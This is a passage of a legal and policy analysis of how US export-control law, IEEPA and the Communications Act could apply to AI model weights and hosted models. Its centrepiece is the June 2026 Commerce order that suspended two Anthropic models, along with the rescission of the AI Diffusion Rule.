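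BIS might be able to make such a change without Congress, because the exclusion is in its own regulations. Those regulations already treat some published encryption software differently, a holdover from the 1990s disputes over encryption code. But requiring a licence to post weights would mean requiring a licence to publish. It remains unclear whether weights are speech, as Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

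According to a third article in Just Security, a model's outputs can threaten national security even if the government controls its weights. A closed model might explain controlled technology to a foreign user, but Congress and the agencies designed the export rules for transfers of fixed information between known parties.

### The repeal and what replaced the control

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's deadlines, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation".

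The legal position then remained confused for eighteen months. One version of the department's press release described the rescission as "announced" and another as "initiated". The department later explained that it had only begun the process, so the rule, including 4E091, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the planned rescission wasn't final. It also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. GAO's conclusions did not lead BIS to start enforcing the control.

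Meanwhile, officials struggled to agree on a replacement. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that would have required operators of the largest foreign chip clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

BIS published the rescission on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS also removed the foreign direct product rule for weights and the licence exception for close allies. BIS kept a few provisions on chips.

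The replacement has no new entry for weights. It concentrates on chips and the data centres that use them.

| Subject | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rules since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights above the threshold | Worldwide licence requirement, with an exception for close allies | No entry on the control list |
| Open weights | No control | No control |
| Weights trained abroad with US technology | Special foreign direct product rule | No special rule |
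| Advanced chips | Worldwide licence requirement, with exceptions | Licence requirements for China and many other countries, now including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions |
| Foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Indirect limits through the chip rules | Licence requirement for the hardware above a set amount of computing power |

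The data-centre control applies when an exporter knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about as much as 760 of Nvidia's H100s provide, a common AI chip released in 2022. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

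This control can affect models indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, the new rule's preamble extends it to data centres whose non-Chinese customers train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. If a developer rents computing power in Malaysia, its choice of customers could therefore determine whether the data centre's operator can get more chips. The government would be influencing who gets a model by controlling the hardware, without classifying the weights.

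BIS may have exceeded its authority by restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the user any commodity, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, an unenacted bill to expand its powers over cloud computing. A data-centre operator could argue that BIS wouldn't have asked Congress for a power it already had. The government would probably answer that it is still regulating the export and use of physical chips, which ECRA clearly covers, and that the bill would only have removed doubt.

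The new rule is an interim final rule, so it is already binding, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and could revise it. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the policy reasons behind the Diffusion Rule would still motivate Trump's officials. So far, that prediction has been more accurate for chips than for weights.

In December 2026, a US developer can generally send closed weights to an ordinary customer in Japan without a licence, however much computation it used to train the model. It still needs a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List, or to knowingly supply them for certain weapons or military-intelligence work. BIS can also impose a new licence requirement on the Japanese sale by sending a letter to that one developer.

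## What happened when export law was used to restrict two AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new AI models. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, for 18 days. The department had a plausible claim to control the model weights. Its claim that using a model over the internet is an export was new and much weaker. The department withdrew the order before any court could rule.

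### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

By June 12, officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

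At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening and left its older models running.

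### The dispute over the evidence

The strongest part of the government's security case is that Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. A serious failure of the safeguards could therefore give anyone with a Fable 5 account the same abilities.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the weakness, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or pull the model. He considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and said the government used the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

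Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It believed the weakness was narrow and exposed no capability that other public models lacked. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a transparent and fair process.

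It's hard for outsiders to judge who was right. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, but it ran those tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. It did have independent support from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who signed an open letter backing its position (Freifeld, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of Commerce that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true,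 since officials might have thought that even very strong safeguards were inadequate for this model. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether they reasoned that way.

Some observers suspected the order was retaliation for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Ball also found it absurd for the government to keep the models from Britain while arguing for sales of advanced chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic,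 saying the company had made the government's legal case for it by advertising how dangerous its product was.

### What changed before access returned

In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The public model, Fable 5, remained restricted until Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

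In those two and a half weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond this repair. It promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic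 described its promises as partly work already under way and partly its own new proposals, so it is difficult to say how much it promised because of the order.

### How an "is informed" letter works

Part 744 of the EAR sets licence requirements for dangerous users and activities. An exporter often can't know that a customer falls into one of these categories, so several sections let BIS inform a particular company that a certain export carries an unacceptable risk and needs a licence.

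If BIS learns that a Chinese company is buying ordinary-looking chips for missile research, it can send the American supplier a letter requiring a licence for any further shipments to that customer. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule first, because the published regulations already contain the general requirement and the letter applies it to one company. Congress has also exempted actions under ECRA from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments.

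Commerce has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. They usually concern specific customers and often come before a broader public restriction. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that the letters don't need their formal sign-off.

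This speed and privacy make sense for a sensitive shipment about to leave for a suspicious buyer, but they are harder to justify for a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, because other developers and customers also need to know what the government will allow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

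### What legal authority did Lutnick cite?

The government did not release the letter, and for several days lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In it, Lutnick relied on two provisions.

The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It expressly lists informing a person of a licence requirement as an example of an interim control, which helps the government.

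Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use he feared or why the restrictions were necessary. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to him on June 18 to ask for the order's factual basis, the technical evaluations, and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

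Commerce did not rely on ECCN 4E091, its unenforced control on model weights. That control would have been of little use here anyway, because ordinary users of Fable 5 never receive the model's weights.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so a user in Toronto can send it a question and get an answer without receiving a copy of the model. For the order to cover that user, Commerce had to treat the exchange as an export or as a "release" of controlled technology.

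Commerce's earlier guidance supports the opposite view. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when the order came out. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

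The government could try three accounts of what Anthropic was exporting:

| What counts as the controlled technology | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who can obtain the weights, and anyone abroad who receives the file | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers from the model | Foreign users who receive those answers | Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and named no particular kind of answer |
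| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote access to software as outside the rules |

The weights are the easiest case because giving a foreign employee a copy is probably a deemed export. But a control limited to the weights would have left Fable 5 open to the public. Rozenshtein points out that it could also have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

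Rozenshtein suggests that the models' answers themselves might be controlled technology. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user the missing instructions for such a tool, Anthropic would quite plausibly have exported that information. This seems to be the government's best theory for a narrower order. It doesn't easily support a ban on all foreign use, since most people use the model for things like essays and spreadsheets. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified which controlled items the models were supposedly necessary for.

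That leaves access itself, where the government's most likely argument involves distillation. Distillation means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The government could argue that a user who can reproduce much of a model's ability has in effect received the technology.

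The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds to the distillation argument by comparing Fable 5 to object code, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to source code. Fable 5's users get even less, because they never have a copy of the program. The argument also applies only to people who send questions on a massive scale, so it might justify limits on heavy foreign use, but not a rule that stops a Canadian lawyer from asking a single question.

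Congress has been considering closing this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. Baker McKenzie explains that it would let Commerce control remote access to an item if its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version, their announcement said that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Sen. McCormick (2025)). The bill helps critics of the June order, as well as data-centre operators who object to the November chip rule, because it suggests that ECRA doesn't already cover remote access. The government can reply that an unenacted bill doesn't change what a 2018 law means, but that reply is weaker because Commerce's earlier guidance took the opposite view of the law.

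BIS has still not published a rule that makes a foreigner's conversation with an American-hosted model an export. The November rule includes a new "is informed" power, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS can use it when computing hardware might go to a restricted data-centre use.

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was outside the EAR because it was already public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers this a plausible defence, but it looks weak because Anthropic had made a service widely available without publishing the weights or letting anyone redistribute them.

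### Did the risk fit the grounds for the letter?

Section 744.22 was an odd choice for a worldwide order because it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the order covered all foreign persons, including civilians. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supported a risk to the United States from foreign military-intelligence services, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

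The government's best reply would be that access could be diverted to China through other countries. A Chinese intelligence officer wouldn't open an account under his own name, and might use one registered in Denmark. If Anthropic couldn't tell real Danish customers from false ones, a licence requirement limited to China would be easy to evade.

The diversion argument has some force for anonymous customers, but much less for people whose identity Anthropic already knew. It hardly explains why the order covered a French engineer on Anthropic's staff, unless officials had some reason to distrust that person. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted all of Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that the original order was broader than the risk required. The argument would also support restricting American customers, because a foreign agent could use an account registered to an American.

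The ECRA provision on emerging technology fits the worldwide scope better because it isn't limited to military intelligence. But it authorises controls on technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational, and Congress required the government to identify them through an interagency process with public notice. The House members asked whether Commerce had completed that process for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and, if not, why it thought it could skip the process. Kessler said in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. That may be right for an ordinary "is informed" letter, but it doesn't clearly answer an objection based on this statute.

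Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items the control list doesn't yet cover. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence. Writing such a rule would take longer, which is a real drawback if officials believe a dangerous capability is already available to the public.

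### How an order about foreigners closed a domestic service

Lutnick's letter did not forbid American citizens to use either model. Anthropic cut off their access because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

A user's location doesn't establish whether they are a foreign person under the EAR, because a British student in Ohio is one and an American tourist in Paris is not. Most websites never ask about citizenship or immigration status, and a customer's own statement may not be enough when a mistake could bring penalties.

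Business customers made the order even harder to comply with. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into their internal tools, and into automated agents that send requests without anyone choosing the model. For instance, a bank in Chicago might buy a programming assistant that uses Fable 5 in the background. If one of the bank's Canadian contractors asks the assistant a question, Anthropic sees only a request from the company that makes the assistant. To comply, Anthropic would have needed that company and the bank to check every user as well.

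Anthropic had about 90 minutes to act, so a complete shutdown was the only safe response. It is less clear that the shutdown had to last 18 days. Anthropic could perhaps have restored access sooner for a few large customers that already screen their staff by citizenship, and Reddie notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The June 26 arrangement shows that granting access one organisation at a time was workable, although it depended on Commerce exempting the partners' foreign employees. Checking the citizenship of every member of the public would have been a much larger project.

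The government can argue that it regulated only exports and that Anthropic chose how to comply, which is formally correct. But a court would probably also consider the practical effect, because officials obtained a domestic shutdown without citing any law that let them order one. Ten days earlier, the President's executive order on AI had ruled out mandatory licensing of models. An export rule that forces a developer to close its American service until officials are satisfied comes very close to mandatory licensing, and would give the developer a reasonable argument under the major questions doctrine.

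A customer, not Anthropic, took the order to court. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 after its Canada-based programmers lost access. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped the case within days of the government lifting the controls.

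So no judge decided whether remote access is an export, and Kessler did not reject the theory. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could compel the next laboratory to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

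## How far do emergency economic powers reach a domestic AI developer?

IEEPA would let the President cut foreigners off from a hosted model without arguing, as Commerce did in June, that using the model is an export. The Act covers dealings with foreigners whether or not anything leaves the country. It gives the President strong powers over a developer's foreign customers and investors, but very little over what an American company does for other Americans. The Act also exempts information, and two courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. The same exemption could protect much of what AI models produce.

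### From a foreign threat to an order

Section 1701 of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* lets the President act only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States and endangers national security, foreign policy or the economy. A dangerous model built in San Francisco doesn't obviously qualify. But officials could argue that the threat is Chinese intelligence officers using the model, or foreign laboratories distilling it, and a court would be very unlikely to second-guess them.

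The President then declares a national emergency, which lasts a year unless he renews it. A new threat requires a new declaration, although a President can try to address a new problem under an existing declaration. The TikTok restrictions relied on an emergency that President Trump had declared fifteen months earlier over foreign adversaries' communications technology.

Once an emergency exists, section 1702 of the U.S. Code (*Presidential authorities*) lets the President investigate, regulate, compel, block or prohibit many kinds of dealings in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". He can also demand records of them. In practice, he usually signs an executive order and leaves the details to a department. He signed the TikTok order on August 6, 2020, and Commerce published its list of forbidden transactions on September 18. Willful violations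 carry up to 20 years in prison, as under ECRA.

### Which parts of the business have a foreign interest?

"Any interest" is very broad. Treasury's sanctions rules generally define property to include contracts and services of any kind, so a foreign customer can have an interest without owning anything tangible.

| Part of the business | Foreign interest | What an order could probably do |
|---|---|---|
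| Foreign customers | Their contracts and the service they receive | Forbid the service or require a licence for it |
| Foreign investors | Their shares, loans and dividends | Freeze existing investments and stop new ones |
| Foreign staff | Their employment contracts and pay | Restrict the company's dealings with them |
| Foreign tenants of the company's servers | Their rental contracts and stored data | End the rental or demand records about it |
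| American customers, staff and investors | None | Nothing directly |
| Weights and methods the company owns outright | None, unless a foreigner has acquired rights in them | Stop a sale or licence to a foreigner |

In June 2024, the Treasury Department used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to forbid Americans to provide people in Russia with cloud services for certain business and industrial-design software. It didn't have to show that the Russian users received a copy of the software. A President could use the same approach to keep a hosted AI model from foreigners, subject to IEEPA's exemption for information.

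The government might also try to reach the whole company through its investors. If a foreign fund owns 3 percent of an AI laboratory, officials could argue that a foreign national has an interest in everything the laboratory owns, including the model weights. I doubt a court would accept this, because a shareholder ordinarily owns shares rather than the company's assets, and the argument would bring nearly every large American company under IEEPA.

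American incorporation is not a complete defence against emergency economic powers. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), an appeals court allowed the government to freeze the assets of an Illinois charity suspected of supporting terrorism. The charity held legal title to its money, but the court thought it enough that foreigners could have a beneficial interest in it. An AI company that secretly worked for a foreign government could be in a similar position. An ordinary laboratory with some foreign shareholders is in a very different one. Domestic companies also have constitutional protections. In *Al Haramain* (2012), another appeals court held that the government had frozen an Oregon charity's assets without the notice and the warrant that the Constitution required.

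The President's power to "compel" under section 1702 is also limited to property in which there is a foreign interest. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the President use IEEPA to make American banks transfer Iranian assets. The President could perhaps force the transfer of a foreign investor's shares in the same way, but could not make a laboratory give its own weights to the Pentagon without first identifying a foreign interest in them.

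Congress added a separate confiscation power to IEEPA in 2001. When the United States is engaged in armed hostilities, or when a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it, the President may take permanent ownership of the property of foreigners who planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in 2003 to take Iraqi government funds held in the United States. During a war, the government could use it to take a hostile state's stake in an AI company or servers that state owned in the United States, but not an American developer's model.

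### The exemption for information

Congress excluded some subjects from the President's powers under IEEPA. Since 1977, the act has barred him from regulating personal communications that don't transfer anything of value. In 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, Congress also protected the import and export of "information or informational materials", and in 1994 it extended that protection to any format or medium of transmission. The President may not regulate any of these "directly or indirectly".

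The TikTok cases tested both exemptions. TikTok, a video app, then belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance and had more than 100 million American users. Trump feared that the Chinese government would collect their data and spread propaganda through the app. Commerce prohibited other companies from distributing the app through app stores from September 27, and from providing hosting and similar services from November 12. Its list of prohibitions did not mention the users.

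In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban a few hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it was regulating only transactions between businesses. Judge Carl Nichols replied that the restrictions would still cut off the films, photographs and news that users shared across borders, so they at least indirectly regulated informational materials. The government also called it "unfathomable" that Congress would stop a President from keeping a foreign government out of the country's data services. Nichols saw some merit in this argument but found no support for it in the statute.

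Three people who made their living partly from TikTok videos brought a second case, *Marland v. Trump*, and on October 30 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked the whole list. Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, call that injunction "extraordinary" because it stopped the President from using national security emergency powers. The U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Notice of Appeal* (2020) within two weeks. Nichols blocked the rest of the list on December 7.

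The two judges used different tests. In *Marland*, Judge Wendy Beetlestone looked at the effect of the restrictions, which would have stopped over 100 million people from exchanging videos. In his second *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* ruling (2020), Nichols asked what the government was trying to control. For example, he said the government might be able to shut down the *New York Times* under IEEPA if the newspaper were smuggling drugs, but not if the aim was to stop the news. He found the government's aims in the documents officials had relied on, which listed data and propaganda as the threats.

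No appeals court ruled on either test. President Biden revoked the TikTok order in 2021, and the government dropped its appeals. Congress later passed a separate statute on TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

Under Nichols's test, the legality of an AI order could depend on how officials justify it. If they cut off foreign users because the model tells people how to break into computer networks, the order targets information and would probably fail in court. The loss of information looks more like a side effect if they cut off a Chinese company to deprive it of computing power or revenue. Beetlestone's test would be harder for the government to satisfy in either case, because a worldwide cut-off would stop a huge number of answers from crossing borders.

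Nichols also found that Commerce had made a procedural error by not considering the obvious alternative of waiting to see whether ByteDance would sell the app. A department acting against an AI model under IEEPA would have to explain why it had rejected obvious alternatives such as better safeguards or identity checks. Developers can't easily make this objection to an order under ECRA, because Congress exempted ECRA from the statute that usually governs judicial review of agency actions.

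### Would answers and weights qualify?

A model's answers have the stronger claim to the statute's exemption for information, because they are mostly text, pictures and computer code, and the exemption covers information in any format. But Treasury's sanctions rules exclude materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions", as well as services that help create information. On that reading, a finished e-book is exempt but a custom report is not, and a model's answers are like custom reports because they are created only when someone asks for them.

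Courts disagree about how much weight this rule deserves. In his first ruling, Nichols avoided the problem because people could film their videos before posting them, whereas a chatbot creates its answers on request. In his second, he rejected Treasury's blanket exclusion because a restriction on services could still be an indirect attempt to control information. But in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), an appeals court accepted Treasury's distinction and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold specialised software to Iranian companies. That court deferred to Treasury's reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. A developer would therefore have a reasonable chance of a different result today, at least in courts that *Amirnazmi* doesn't bind.

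The exemption for personal communications would help less. Nichols held that a phone company's or platform's profit doesn't count as a transfer of value, because only the people communicating matter. But when a subscriber talks to a chatbot, the developer is effectively the other party, and it charges for the conversation. It's also doubtful that a conversation with a machine is "personal" in the sense Congress meant in 1977, when it was thinking of letters, telegrams and phone calls.

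Model weights are harder to classify than a model's answers. The statute lists CD-ROMs as an example of informational materials, so a digital file can clearly qualify, and a developer that posts an open-weight model publishes it much as others publish a data set. The government would reply that people use weights to run a machine and learn almost nothing by reading them. Treasury has taken a similar position on software in its Iran rules, where the exemption does not cover exports of software subject to the EAR. The report on the 1994 amendment, which *Marland* quotes, said that no embargo may restrict information "protected under the First Amendment". If courts follow that report, whether the exemption covers weights could depend on whether they are speech, which is unsettled.

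The exemption also has two exceptions. Under the U.S. Code, it doesn't protect exports "otherwise controlled" under two named sections of an older export statute. Congress repealed those sections when it passed ECRA in 2018 but left the reference in place. The government would argue that ECRA took over their role, while a developer would argue that the exception now refers to nothing. This dispute matters less while the control list has no entry for weights.

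The other exception covers acts that the Espionage Act forbids. Nichols refused to apply it to ordinary users' videos because the Act concerns defense secrets. For the same reason, the exception probably wouldn't cover a commercial model, but it could easily cover a Pentagon copy trained on classified reports.

### The tariff ruling of February 2026

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise the President to impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then taxed imports from nearly every country. The government relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation. The Court said that regulating something doesn't ordinarily include taxing it, and that no earlier President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years.

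The vote was 6 to 3, but the six didn't agree on the reasoning:

| Justices | Position |
|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs, both on its ordinary meaning and under the major questions doctrine |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs on its ordinary meaning, so the doctrine is unnecessary |
| Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh | Dissented |

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), he thought courts should be sceptical when officials claim an emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it isn't a holding. A lower court could find it persuasive in an AI case but wouldn't have to follow it.

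The ruling does little to protect a developer's foreign business. The majority described IEEPA's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples. An order forbidding a developer to serve Chinese customers fits that description well. The Court also declined to say how far the power to regulate imports extends beyond tariffs. But if a President used IEEPA to demand a share of a developer's foreign sales, he would face the same legal problem as with tariffs, and a more serious one because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

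A claim that IEEPA lets the President require a license for every advanced model, including those sold only to Americans, would be much weaker. It would be new and have huge economic consequences, both of which Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett found suspicious. The other three justices in the majority might not need the major questions doctrine to reject it, because purely American sales don't involve any foreign interest.

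Intermediate cases are harder to predict. Suppose the President barred all foreign nationals from a model, knowing that the developer would have to shut it down for everyone. The three dissenters might well support him. Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply in foreign affairs, and Roberts rejected this mainly because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone. Roberts left room for a different answer on "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Gorsuch pointed out that the liberal justices had often read broad emergency statutes generously. A security order on foreign access could therefore win over some of the justices who ruled against the tariffs.

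### How presidents have used IEEPA for technology

The longest-running example is the export control system itself. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in August 2001. President Bush declared a national emergency, partly because of the lapse, and kept the EAR in force under IEEPA. The regulations rested on emergency power for seventeen years, until Congress gave them a permanent statute, ECRA, in 2018. If a court ruled that ECRA doesn't cover remote access to AI models, a President might try to use IEEPA again to fill the gap. IEEPA's exemption for information would then apply, which it doesn't when Commerce acts under ECRA.

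The national emergency Trump declared in May 2019 also led to Commerce's rules on the information and communications technology supply chain. These rules let the department review, restrict or forbid transactions in technology from companies that foreign adversaries own, control or direct. In 2024, Commerce used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The rules mostly concern technology coming into the country, so they would affect an American developer as a buyer. Commerce could stop the developer from using a Chinese company's servers, or perhaps from building a product on a Chinese model. The rules give the department no general control over models that Americans develop.

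The proposed duty on cloud companies would reach further into domestic business. On January 19, 2021, Trump ordered Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreigners who rent computing power to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

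Commerce proposed a rule covering both duties in January 2024:

- Providers would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and would have to check who the customer was.
- Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to do the same.
- Providers would report a foreign customer's large training run to Commerce.
- Commerce could restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in countries with serious hacking problems.

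The department hadn't issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the instruction behind the reporting duty, but he left in place his own 2021 instruction to identify customers.

The government would have a fairly strong case for the identification duty, since IEEPA expressly lets the President demand records of transactions that involve foreigners. A provider could object that it would have to question every American customer as well. That would be inconvenient and reduce customers' privacy, but it is far milder than shutting a model down. The duty could also prevent another shutdown like the one in June, because the developer would already know which customers to cut off.

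### Could section 706 reach a data centre?

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) contains two powers that might matter to an AI company, and neither requires a foreign interest in any property.

Under the first, the President may close or take control of radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. This is the easier condition to meet, but a data centre isn't a radio station. The section also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, but only those suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, so it doesn't extend to computers in general. Congress set that limit because in the early 1950s it was worried about enemy bombers following radio signals.

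The second power covers "any facility or station for wire communication". Congress added it in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. The President must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States, and may then close the facility, remove its equipment or let a government department use it, with just compensation to the owner. The power ends no later than six months after the war or the threat does.

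The Communications Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental to" transmission by wire or cable. A data centre that serves a chatbot receives and sends messages by cable, so the government could argue that it is one of those facilities. The developer would answer that the centre's main job is computing and that the cables are incidental to that. On the government's reading, every office with an internet connection would be a wire communication facility, and a President could take over most of the economy by proclaiming a threat of war.

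The developer's reading seems better, particularly for a data centre used only for training. Such a site may exchange little data with the outside world, while its chips exchange vast amounts with each other. Those internal links do carry signals by wire, but it's hard to believe Congress had anything like them in mind in 1942. A court that took the major questions doctrine seriously would want much clearer statutory language before applying the statute to them.

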